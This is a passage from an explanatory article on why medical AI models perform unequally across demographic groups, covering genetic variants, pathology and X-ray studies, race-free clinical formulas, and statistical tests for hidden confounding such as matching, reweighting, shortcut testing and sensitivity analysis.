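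Martin and colleagues compared carriers with non-carriers of the same ethnicity, so differences in income or healthcare between racial groups cannot easily explain the results. This makes the evidence for a genetic cause unusually strong. Male carriers and non-carriers had similar risk factors before diagnosis, but carriers were diagnosed 4.1 years later on average (uncertainty range 0.6 to 7.7 years). Male carriers also had 37% higher odds of complications in small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes (uncertainty range 1% to 86%). A variant that distorts only a test result can therefore leave carriers with more advanced disease by the time they enter a dataset.

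### Mutations that change how a tumour looks

Genetic differences can also affect how the disease itself looks. In cancer, driver mutations are changes in a tumour's DNA that help it grow. Most arise during a person's life rather than being inherited, so how common they are in a group can depend on exposures such as tobacco smoke as well as on ancestry.

A driver mutation changes how tumour cells grow, which can alter the cell shapes and arrangements seen under a microscope. If the mutation is common in the training examples of one type of cancer, a model may learn to treat that appearance as a sign of the cancer. It will then do worse on tumours of the same type that lack the mutation, which make up a larger share of cases in groups where the mutation is rare.

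As an illustration, suppose a mutation is present in 50% of Group 1's tumours and 15% of Group 2's. A model detects 90% of tumours with the mutation and 70% of those without it, whichever group the patient belongs to. Its true positive rates are:

- Group 1: 0.50 × 90% + 0.50 × 70% = 80%
- Group 2: 0.15 × 90% + 0.85 × 70% = 73%

If the cancer is equally common in both groups, this is a presentation shift, which joint balancing does not correct. But better training could narrow the gap, as with severity. If it raised the detection rate for tumours without the mutation from 70% to 85%, the true positive rates in the two groups would be about 88% and 86%.

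### The Harvard pathology study

A team led from Harvard Medical School tested four AI models on tissue slides from 20 types of cancer in a study published in December 2025. Caruso, in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, the school's own account, reports that performance differed by self-reported race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had difficulty distinguishing subtypes of lung cancer in African American and male patients, and subtypes of breast cancer in younger patients.

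One explanation was that some groups supplied fewer training samples. However, the models sometimes performed worse for one group even when sample sizes were comparable, and further analysis pointed to two other possible causes:

- Some cancers are more common in certain groups, and the models may become better at diagnosing them in those groups.
- The models may detect driver mutations and use them as a proxy for the type of cancer, so they do worse in groups where those mutations are less common.

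Joint balancing might help when a cancer is more common in one group, but it cannot correct a difference in how common a mutation is among patients with the same cancer.

The researchers then developed a training method called FAIR-Path, based on contrastive learning. Ordinary contrastive learning trains a model to give similar internal features to examples of the same category and different ones to examples of different categories. FAIR-Path emphasises differences between types of cancer and plays down differences between demographic groups. It reduced the disparities by around 88%.

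This is strong evidence against the claim that hidden biological differences make performance gaps unavoidable. FAIR-Path did not change the patients' mutations or how common each cancer was, so most of the measured disparity must have depended on what the models had learned. Kun-Hsing Yu, the study's senior author, takes the result to mean that developers can reduce bias even without completely fair, representative data. The Mass General Brigham study supports the same conclusion, since foundation models narrowed racial gaps more than reweighting did.

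The result does not prove that mutations caused the gaps, because the method could also have made the models ignore other differences between groups. A percentage reduction in disparities also does not show how accuracy changed for each group. In the earlier skin-lesion experiment, penalising a network for revealing patients' sex narrowed the gap partly by making the network worse for both sexes.

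A carrier with diabetes and a healthy non-carrier can have the same HbA1c result. If a model receives nothing else that distinguishes them, no training method can make it diagnose both correctly. Retraining may help with tumour slides, because a tumour without a particular mutation may still show other signs of cancer that a model can learn to use.

### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

An apparent difference between groups in tissue slides can come from the hospitals that prepared them, as with X-rays pooled from several hospitals. Before scanning a tissue sample, a hospital preserves it, cuts it into thin slices and stains it with dyes. Differences in chemicals, timing and scanners leave recognisable patterns in the image, which a model can mistake for a feature of the tumour.

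*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) studied slides from more than 3,000 patients across six types of cancer, taken from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection with samples from many hospitals. A neural network identified the hospital each slide came from with an average AUC of at least 0.964 for every cancer. Correcting the colours lowered the AUC, but it stayed above 0.85. Ancestry, tumour stage and some mutations also varied between hospitals, so a model that recognised the hospital could infer something about a patient's ethnicity.

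The researchers used slides from a single hospital to separate the effects of staining from those of biology. They picked 23 of 69 patients' slides at random and trained models to recognise them. They varied how many of the 23 had an artificial staining defect and how many came from tumours without oestrogen receptors. The lack of these receptors is a biological difference that is easy to see in tissue. When all 23 had the defect, the AUC was 1.00, and colour correction lowered it to no less than 0.934. The results were similar to those for real hospitals, so the researchers concluded that the models recognised hospitals mainly by technical differences rather than differences between their patients.

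Howard and colleagues then trained models to predict 58 features, including mutations, tumour stage and survival. In one version, slides from the same hospital could appear in both the training and test data. In the other, the researchers kept each hospital's slides together, so the models were tested only on hospitals that were not in their training data. The models could predict 56 of the features in the first version. Keeping hospitals separate lowered the AUC for 51 of them, and 20 were no longer predictable. A model that seems to detect a mutation may therefore be identifying a hospital where the mutation is common. Some of the lost accuracy could still reflect real biology specific to certain hospitals' patients.

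Newer pathology models have the same weakness. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that all ten foundation models tested strongly represented the hospital a slide came from in their internal features. When the models made classification errors, they tended to confuse a tumour with other kinds of tissue from the same hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), researchers could identify the hospital from the features of nine of these models with 93% to 99% accuracy. A later analysis of 20 models found that none was fully robust to differences between hospitals, and that correcting both the slides' colours and the models' features did not eliminate the loss of accuracy. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (July 2026) describes attempts to retrain ten models to represent tissue and cancer type more strongly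 than the hospital.

The Harvard team also used slides from many institutions. If patients from different groups tended to come from different hospitals, hospital-specific signatures in the slides could have contributed to the gaps, and FAIR-Path could have worked partly by making the models rely less on those signatures.

### Environment and care

Hospital signatures are probably not the only reason models can recognise race in tissue. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* covers 1.3 million slides from Mount Sinai, a New York health system that stains and scans its slides centrally. Models trained on these slides could still predict self-reported race, with an AUC ranging from 0.526 in the pancreas, close to guessing, to 0.793 in skin. When training grouped patients with similar diagnoses, the AUC for skin was still 0.728.

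The models may not have detected genetic differences in disease. Some of the same researchers had earlier traced part of the signal in skin to its outer layer, where pigmentation is a plausible source. Race is also an imperfect proxy for ancestry, and it reflects social conditions, environment and healthcare. For example, a group exposed to more air pollution may have more carbon deposits in its lungs, and a group with poor access to care may have its tumours removed later. The Mount Sinai researchers could not separate these causes.

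The genetic explanation is much better supported for HbA1c than for the pathology models. The HbA1c researchers knew who carried the variant, compared people within the same ethnic group and checked blood glucose separately. The evidence that driver mutations cause gaps in cancer diagnosis is less direct, and even a real difference in mutations between groups could come from different exposures.

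### Removing race from clinical formulas

Doctors used race as a substitute for unmeasured biology long before AI. A standard formula estimated kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that accumulates in the blood when the kidneys fail. It assigned Black patients better kidney function than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex, on the assumption that Black people have more muscle. Oza (2026) reports in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* that this adjustment inflated their estimates by around 16% to 21%, which could hide severe disease and delay a transplant.

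A national task force recommended a formula without race in 2021. In July 2022, the network that runs the US transplant system banned formulas that included race, according to *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024). In January 2023, the network introduced a policy to give affected Black patients credit for the waiting time they had lost.

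By mid-2025, more than 21,000 patients had received a correction, averaging 1.7 years. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* describes a study, published in March 2026, that compared transplant rates before and after the policy. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. Other patients' chances did not fall, though Rohan Khazanchi, one of the researchers, told Oza that this might be because more kidneys became available. He also warned that the policy favours people who had regular access to care, since they are more likely to have the old test results needed for a correction.

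Changing the formula for estimating kidney function does not automatically change treatment. Marika Cusick, who led a study of more than 547,000 patients, points out in Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* that doctors do not base their decisions on the estimate alone.

The best replacement for race is often a more direct measurement. Cystatin C is another substance in the blood that indicates kidney function, and muscle affects it less. In March 2026, US heart disease guidelines replaced a formula that included race with a set of risk equations called PREVENT. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), the physician LaShyra Nolen explains that PREVENT uses factors such as kidney health, diabetes and postcode, and that researchers developed and tested it on data from 6 million people. Nolen considers it both more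 accurate and fairer. Because PREVENT also uses newer data and more risk factors, any gain in accuracy cannot be attributed to the removal of race alone.

The transition was still incomplete in late 2026. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports in November that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. But Oza counts dozens of tools that still use race, and Nolen notes that some heart failure guidelines do too. McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, reports that health systems have adopted the new kidney formula unevenly. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for the new formula to replace an older equation, developed from data on 249 White men, in setting drug doses.

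Removing race can also change comparisons between healthcare providers. Medicare, the US public insurance programme, used race and ethnicity when calculating death rates at dialysis centres, but officials cut back on collecting this information in July 2025. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big* (2026) warns that thousands of centres could appear to get better or worse without any change in their care.

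## Tests for hidden confounding in a performance gap

Researchers cannot rule out severity as a cause of a performance gap if their dataset does not record it. Suppose a model detects 88% of the ill patients in Group 1 and 74% of those in Group 2. The same counts could arise because Group 2 has more mild cases, as in the earlier illustration, or because the model is worse at recognising the disease in Group 2 even though both groups have the same mix of cases.

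Researchers therefore test things they can measure. Some tests use a recorded stand-in for the hidden factor, such as age. Others look for an effect that confounding would produce, such as a performance gap that persists for one hospital's patients whichever model is used. A null result rules out only the confounding that the test could have detected.

### Matching the patients in the test set

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested whether racial gaps would remain if the groups had similar ages and disease rates. They trained one model on CheXpert, a chest X-ray collection from Stanford, and another on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston. In CheXpert, Black patients were 5 to 8 years younger on average than White and Asian patients. Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) appeared on 33%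 of Black patients' X-rays, compared with 41% for White patients.

The team built new test sets by drawing images at random, with repeats, until the three racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates. They did not retrain the models. They set each model's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.20 across all patients.

One of the labels was "no finding". A false positive for this label is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy.

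| CheXpert result | Test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", false positive rate | Original | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| "No finding", false positive rate | Matched | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pleural effusion, true positive rate | Original | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Pleural effusion, true positive rate | Matched | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Matching removed the racial gap in "no finding" errors on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, it lowered Black patients' false positive rate from 0.25 to 0.21 and raised White patients' rate from 0.19 to 0.20. The cause was probably age or disease mix, because changing how common a label is does not by itself change the false positive rate.

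The gap for pleural effusion hardly changed. Black patients also had a lower false positive rate for this label, so part of the problem is that the model gives them lower scores in general. But on the matched CheXpert images, their AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.87 for White patients, so a lower threshold for Black patients would not make the model equally accurate for them.

When matching patients on certain variables removes a performance gap, those variables, or others correlated with them, account for the gap. For example, if younger patients also have milder disease, matching on age removes part of the difference in severity too. Explaining a gap does not help the patients whose disease the model misses. When a gap remains after matching, the cause could be unrecorded differences in severity, wrong labels, poor images or a model that works less well for the group, and matching cannot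 show which.

Repeated images can also make the results look more certain than they are. For "no finding" on CheXpert, the uncertainty range for Black patients' true positive rate narrowed from 0.80–0.88 to 0.80–0.82, although the matched test set contained no new patients. Matching by race also changed the comparison by sex. The true positive rate was 0.79 for both women and men in the original test set, but 0.78 for women and 0.82 for men in the matched one.

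### Swapping the training data

If a model learned its bias from its training data, a model trained on different data should have a different performance gap. Glocker and colleagues therefore took the model trained on each collection and tested it on patients from the other.

The gaps were mostly the same whether the model was trained on MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert. On CheXpert patients, both models had a false positive rate for "no finding" of 0.23 for Black patients and 0.20 for White patients. For pleural effusion, the model trained on MIMIC-CXR had a true positive rate of 0.69 for Black patients and 0.74 for White patients, compared with 0.71 and 0.77 for the model trained on CheXpert. The researchers took this as a sign that the gaps came from the make-up of the test set.

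A gap that changed with the training data would have suggested that the models were the cause. The models could still be the cause even though the gap did not change, because models trained on separate datasets can learn the same bias if the datasets share a flaw. Both datasets come from American hospitals, and in both, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports.

### The dispute over underdiagnosis

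These experiments followed a dispute about whether AI models overlook disease in disadvantaged groups. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on the NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR datasets separately, and on all 707,626 images together. They defined a group's underdiagnosis rate as its false positive rate for "no finding".

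On MIMIC-CXR, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. NIH was an exception, with the highest rates among men and patients over 80.

The researchers also considered whether the models were less reliable overall for these groups. If so, the models would have more often labeled ill patients healthy and healthy patients ill. Instead, the groups with a higher rate of the first error had a lower rate of the second. The researchers concluded that the models were selectively underdiagnosing these groups.

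In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the experiment could not establish this. When groups differ in age and disease but share one threshold, the two error rates can also move in opposite directions. In CheXpert, for example, 21% of the X-rays of Black women under 40 were labelled "no finding", compared with 9% for Black women over 40. Resampling, reweighting or adjusting thresholds can correct such differences.

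Their other objection concerns the labels. If doctors underdiagnose a group, some of its ill patients are labeled "healthy". Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random, so the test labels would contain the same errors as the training labels. For example, a group might have 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, but doctors recorded 20 of the ill patients as healthy.

| | Model that copies the doctors' errors | Model that diagnoses everyone correctly |
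|---|---|---|
| Ill patients whom the model calls healthy | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Apparent errors among the 120 patients recorded as healthy | 0 (0%) | 20 (17%) |

If another group has correct labels and both models diagnose it perfectly, the harmful model appears to have no performance gap and the correct model appears to have a 17-point gap. Researchers can interpret a gap as underdiagnosis only if they assume that the test labels are largely right. But the training labels come from the same source, so they would be largely right too, and the models could not have learned underdiagnosis from them.

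Bernhardt and colleagues leave open whether the models were fair, arguing that researchers need to know or assume how the labels went wrong before they can tell. They consider new labels the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one, if underdiagnosis has corrupted the existing ones. The existing labels are imperfect. When radiologists checked part of CheXpert, the software's "no finding" labels scored only 0.76 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and wrongly added labels.

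A second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), appeared in the same journal, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a joint reply to both. They had already conceded part of the point in their original paper, which notes that the labels come from clinical records and may contain the bias in question, and that the disparities probably originate in the data. They were concerned that models could then magnify the bias. They also explained that separate thresholds are a poor solution because small groups make the thresholds imprecise and self-reported race has unclear boundaries.

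With matched test sets, the racial gap in "no finding" disappeared on CheXpert and shrank on MIMIC-CXR, which supports the critics on that gap. Three of the four researchers who built those test sets had also written the critique, but the data and code are public, so others can check the result. The matching did not test the claims about Hispanic patients or patients with Medicaid. It also left the labels unchanged, so it can't show whether the models repeat doctors' mistakes.

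The newer vision-language model that Yang and colleagues tested on MIMIC-CXR shows similar gaps. Its false positive rate for "no finding" differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. The model cannot have learned this gap from errors in extracted labels, because it was trained directly on radiologists' reports. But the reports may contain the same diagnostic errors.

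### Weighting the population to match a group

Resampling discards some patients and repeats others. Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation that uses every patient once:

1. Choose a control variable that might explain the gap, such as age, the disease label or the model's risk score.
2. Train a separate model to estimate, from the control variable alone, the probability that a patient belongs to the group in question.
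3. Weight every patient in the whole population by that probability. The control variable then has the same distribution in the weighted population as in the group.
4. Measure the diagnostic model's performance on the weighted population and, without weights, on the group itself.
5. Subtract the first result from the second, and repeat the calculation on random resamples of the patients to estimate its uncertainty.

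If the difference is close to zero, the control variable accounts for the gap between the group and the population. If not, something else contributes.

Suppose the dataset in the earlier severity illustration, with 100 ill patients in each group, did record severity. Group 1 has 80 severe and 20 mild cases, and Group 2 has 40 severe and 60 mild. The model detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. Each case is weighted by Group 2's share of cases at that severity, which is 1/3 for the 120 severe cases and 3/4 for the 80 mild ones. The weighted population has the equivalent of 40 severe and 60 mild cases, and the model's true positive rate on it is 74%. This equals the rate for Group 2, so severity explains the gap.

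Now suppose the model detects only 50% of mild cases in Group 2. The group's true positive rate falls to 68%, only 1.5 points below the weighted population's 69.5%, because most mild cases in the population come from Group 2. Weighting Group 1 alone to match Group 2 would give 74%, a difference of 6 points. Pfohl and colleagues mention such direct comparisons but warn that they can be unstable. For example, if Group 1 had only one or two mild cases, those patients would get very large weights. Weighting the whole population avoids this because no weight can exceed 1.

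The choice of control variable determines what a result means. Suppose the diagnostic model receives the recorded features but not the group:

- **Controlling for the features** removes the gap if patients with the same features have the same risk in every group. A gap that remains shows that group membership carries further information about the label. A hidden factor could be the reason, but so could a simple difference in how common the disease is.
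- **Controlling for the label** removes the gap if the disease looks the same in every group and differs only in how common it is.
- **Neither control** is generally enough if an unrecorded factor changes the risk or the appearance of the disease. A gap that survives both is therefore a reason to suspect hidden confounding.

The researchers confirmed these patterns in simulations and then tried the method on US census data. Recorded features explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups in how well a model predicted income, but less of the gap in how well a model predicted who had public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model also improved its predictions for nearly every group, which is further evidence that the other features were missing relevant information.

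A model can be badly fitted even if the performance gap between groups falls to zero after controlling for a confounder. Suppose a model misses most disease in older patients because it trained on too few of them, and one group is older than the rest. Controlling for age removes the gap because the model is equally bad for older patients in every group. Age explains the gap, but collecting more X-rays of older patients might have closed it. Controlling for the risk score has a similar weakness. If a disease is equally common in every group, a useless model that gives everyone the average risk will pass the test.

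A null result is also unreliable when the features predict a patient's group almost perfectly. Hardly any patients from different groups then have comparable features, so controlling for the features appears to explain the gap whatever its real cause. Even a sound result does not show whether researchers should adjust for a factor that unequal care produced.

### Shortcut testing

A model may perform unequally across groups because it uses signs of group membership as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Researchers have often tested for this by freezing a trained model and checking whether a simple classifier can predict patients' race from its internal features. Glocker and colleagues showed that this check is not enough. They applied it to a network trained only on everyday photographs, which could not have learned anything about race from X-rays. On CheXpert, the classifier identified White,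 Asian and Black patients from this network's features with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79, almost the same as with a network trained to detect disease. Even with a network whose weights were random, the AUCs were 0.67 to 0.75. These results support Petersen and colleagues' warning that a model need not use the group information in its features.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues varied how much group information a model contained and measured the effect on the performance gap. They gave a chest X-ray model a second task, predicting the patient's age, and either rewarded or penalised features that helped with this task during training. They trained 125 models, five at each of 25 strengths of reward or penalty. For each model, they measured how accurately its features predicted age and how much its true and false positive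 rates changed with age. If the gap grows as the features predict age more accurately, the model is probably using a shortcut.

The researchers first applied the test to pleural effusion in the NIH collection, where patients with the condition were about three years older on average than those without it. They then removed some patients to create one version of the data with an age difference of 11.2 years and another with none. They also tested models for an enlarged heart and for acne. In the table, a positive correlation means that models with more group information performed more unequally.

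| Condition and training data | Group information | Correlation | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion, original data | Age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Pleural effusion, wider age difference | Age | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Pleural effusion, ages matched | Age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, CheXpert | Race | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne, skin images | Age | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The test detected the shortcut that the researchers had strengthened, and it found no shortcut after they matched the ages. Matching also made the models fairer without reducing their average AUC. Among models whose features predicted age about equally well, those trained on matched data performed almost equally across ages, while those trained on the biased data did not.

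A positive result suggests that reducing the model's information about the patient attribute could help. For an enlarged heart, some models with less information about race were fairer than the original and just as accurate. For pleural effusion, reducing age information improved fairness but lowered accuracy somewhat.

A null result means the gap probably has another main cause. The acne model was worse at detecting acne in older patients. The test found no clear sign that it used age as a shortcut, even though patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others. Brown and colleagues suggest that a condition may look different in different groups, or that some groups may have poorer labels or data. But the *p*-value of 0.07 is too close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 to rule out a weak shortcut, and these *p*-values reflect variation between trained models rather than between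 samples of patients.

The test cannot rule out confounding by severity because it treats disease as either present or absent. Brown and colleagues note that differences in severity or subtype between groups could create other shortcuts. The test also will not work if the trained models do not vary widely in how much group information they encode, or if some groups are too small to measure their error rates well.

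*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a stronger link between group information and performance gaps. Across models trained on MIMIC-CXR with different settings, the correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung. These models also differed in other ways, so the correlations are weaker evidence of causation than Brown's deliberate changes.

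The same study tested the models at other hospitals. For 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Closing a gap in one dataset therefore doesn't show that the developers have removed its cause. Models with less demographic information often had the smallest gaps at new hospitals.

### Auditing the dataset before training

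Shortcut testing requires developers to suspect a particular attribute and train many models. G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, instead searches a dataset for suspicious attributes before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which builds on an earlier version for images, *Data AUDIT* (2023). *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the work, according to ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

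The tool gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the disease label:

utility = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | attribute),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label and *H*(*Y* | attribute) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The researchers rescale the result and correct it for chance agreement. Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. For images, the tool trains separate networks on ill and healthy patients, so that they cannot guess the attribute just by recognising the disease. An attribute with high scores on both measures could serve as a shortcut.

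The team audited a public collection of 25,331 skin images, leaving out those with missing information:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's height can reveal which camera or clinic produced the image, even though it has nothing to do with cancer. ICT Health reports that the images came from two clinics with different cameras, and that one clinic treated mainly high-risk patients and often placed rulers beside lesions to track their growth. A model could learn to associate the camera or the ruler with cancer. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes another case, in which a model produced 40% more false positives on images where clinicians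 had marked the skin.

Drenkow and colleagues estimate how much damage such a shortcut could do by adding an artificial mark to the images and making it as informative about the label as the real attribute. They train a model on these images and test it on others in which the mark indicates the opposite diagnosis. For the most suspicious attributes in the skin collection, the AUC falls by about 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, since the mark is always visible and no real hospital is likely to reverse the pattern completely.

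The tool also works on text and tables. In 5,201 extracts from medical notes, clinical specialty was a more likely shortcut than race or sex for two of three tasks in detecting stigmatising language. But specialty can be a proxy for both, because all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as the lack of a temperature reading.

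A high score justifies investigation but does not prove bias, because a genuine sign of disease would also score highly. A low score rules out an attribute only as a direct shortcut to the label. In jointly balanced data, for example, group membership has zero utility by design, yet one group may still have much milder disease. The tool also cannot score severity or a gene variant that nobody recorded.

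### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the proposed cause could not have had an effect. For example, a flu vaccine cannot prevent flu deaths when no flu is circulating. If vaccinated people also die less often at those times, they were probably healthier to begin with.

The same reasoning can help explain a performance gap. Suppose a model detects lung tumours less well in women, and researchers want to know whether the tumours look different or the images are poorer. They could train a second model to detect small metal clips from earlier surgery. A woman's biology does not change how a metal clip looks, so if this second model also misses more clips in women, image quality is a likely cause. If it detects clips equally well in both sexes, poor image quality is a less likely cause. The test cannot show whether severity differs, because advanced cancer does not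 make a clip easier to see.

To test for late referral, researchers would need a different control, such as a bone fracture that sends almost everyone to hospital immediately. If one group's fractures are also harder to detect, late referral cannot be the whole explanation for the gap. If the gap appears only for diseases that develop slowly, late referral remains plausible, but a biological difference between the groups in those diseases could also explain it.

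Glocker and colleagues' network trained on everyday photographs was a negative control for a test rather than for a performance gap. The network could not have learned a shortcut from X-rays, yet the test still gave a positive result. A positive result for another network therefore does not prove that it learned such a shortcut.

A negative control depends on two assumptions. The hidden factor must affect the control in much the same way as it affects the disease, and the proposed cause must not affect the control at all. Researchers usually have to defend both assumptions with medical knowledge.

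### Comparison with randomised trials

Researchers can't assign people to a race or sex at random, but they can randomise treatment or testing. Unrecorded severity then no longer influences who is treated or tested, so researchers can check ordinary records against the randomised data.

Suppose a trial finds that 8% of patients given a drug die, compared with 10% of those given a placebo. In hospital records, 12% of treated patients and 10% of untreated patients die, because doctors give the drug to the sickest. After researchers adjust for recorded severity, the death rates are 11% and 10%. The drug still looks harmful, so the records probably fail to capture how ill the treated patients were. If the mismatch with the trial is larger for one demographic group, the records may describe that group's severity less well, which would affect any model trained on them.

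Agreement with the trial is reassuring, but only for that treatment and those patients. Two errors can cancel out, and a variable that captures severity well enough to compare treatments may not explain why a scan is hard to read. Disagreement can have causes other than hidden confounding, since trials often exclude very ill patients and hospitals may give the drug at different doses.

Randomised testing is a more direct way to check whether selective testing causes a performance gap. If a hospital tests a random sample of patients, regardless of what their doctors would have ordered, it can find ill people whom the usual records label as healthy. A gap that appears in the usual records but not in the random sample probably comes from who gets tested. If both have the same gap, selective testing is unlikely to be the main cause. The sample has to be large when the disease is rare, and it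 can become selective again if some patients refuse the test.

### Measuring the hidden factor in some patients

The most direct test is to measure the suspected factor. Doing this for a whole dataset may cost too much, but a random sample from each group can be enough. Specialists can grade disease severity on a few hundred scans without knowing the patient's group or the model's prediction. A laboratory can test stored blood for a gene variant. Researchers can then compare the model's performance across groups for patients with the same grade or variant.

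Suppose specialists grade 200 ill patients from each group in the severity illustration:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases detected | 152 of 160 (95%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Mild cases detected | 24 of 40 (60%) | 72 of 120 (60%) |
| All ill patients detected | 176 of 200 (88%) | 148 of 200 (74%) |

The gap of 14 points disappears among patients with the same severity. This is much stronger evidence than a match on age, because severity is the suspected factor. But with only 40 mild cases in Group 1, the difference between the groups in mild disease has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. To reduce it to 5 points, researchers would need around 740 mild cases from each group. They would have to grade the severity of about 3,700 ill patients from Group 1, where mild cases are rare, and 1,230 from Group 2.

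If a gap remains among patients with the same severity grade, measured severity does not fully explain it. But the grade may be too crude, like the standard X-ray grade that missed much of the damage behind Black patients' knee pain. Specialists could also re-read the scans in the sample to check the disease labels, which would address Bernhardt and colleagues' main objection.

Genotyping is precise, but it tests only the variants that researchers choose. At the UK Biobank rates given earlier, 1,000 Black men would include enough carriers of the Asahi variant of *G6PD* for a useful comparison with non-carriers. If a diabetes model misses more disease in carriers than in non-carriers of the same ethnicity, the variant is a likely cause. If the model performs equally well in both groups, another variant or a difference in care could still explain the gap between ethnic groups.

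The sample has to be random. Patients who already have a genetic test or a detailed severity grade are often those whose doctors were most worried, so existing measurements can reproduce the bias that researchers are trying to detect.

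## Calculating how much a hidden factor could explain

Researchers who cannot measure a hidden factor can still calculate how strong it would have to be to explain a performance gap. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis.

An early example comes from the debate over smoking. In 1958, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers get more lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied a year later that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers to explain the link, as Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017) recount in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*. Such a large difference seemed unlikely, which strengthened the case against smoking even though nobody had measured the predisposition.

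To test whether a hidden factor could explain a performance gap, researchers first assume a limit on the factor's strength. They then calculate the range of possible gaps between comparable patients that are consistent with the data and the limit. If this range excludes zero, no hidden factor within the limit can explain the whole gap.

### A factor with two levels

The simplest case is a factor with two levels, such as mild and severe disease, that affects detection equally in both groups. Its contribution to the gap is

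(detection rate for severe cases − detection rate for mild cases) × (severe share in Group 1 − severe share in Group 2).

In the earlier severity illustration, this was 0.35 × 0.40, the full 14 points.

Now suppose that researchers do not know the shares of severe cases but have reason to believe they differ between the groups by at most 20 percentage points. Severity then explains at most 0.35 × 0.20 = 7 points of the gap, leaving at least 7 unexplained. If the researchers also do not know which group has more severe disease, severity could instead be making the measured gap smaller, so the gap between equally ill patients could be anywhere from 7 to 21 points.

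The effect on detection may be uncertain too. The table shows the smallest gap that could remain between equally ill patients, in percentage points, for several invented limits:

| Largest effect of severity on detection | Shares differ by up to 10 points | Up to 20 points | Up to 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| 35 points | 10.5 | 7 | 0 |
| 50 points | 9 | 4 | −6 |

At −6, the model could actually be better at detecting equally severe disease in Group 2.

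For a disease with many stages, the effect becomes the difference in detection between the stages that are easiest and hardest to detect. The difference in shares becomes the proportion of one group's patients who would have to change stage for both groups to have the same mix of stages. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit on the hidden factor's contribution, because not every patient who changes stage would move between the two extremes.

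If severity affects detection differently in the two groups, the gap between equally ill patients depends on which group's case mix is used to calculate it. In the earlier variation where the model detects fewer mild cases in Group 2, that gap is 6 points with Group 2's case mix and 2 points with Group 1's.

### The E-value

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a limit that does not require two levels or equal effects. It uses ratios instead of differences. In the severity illustration, the model misses 26% of ill patients in Group 2 and 12% in Group 1, a ratio of 2.17. Two other ratios describe the hidden factor:

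- *R*<sub>1</sub> is how many times as common a level of the factor is in Group 2 as in Group 1, taking the level with the largest ratio. Mild cases make up 60% and 20% of the groups, so *R*<sub>1</sub> is 3.
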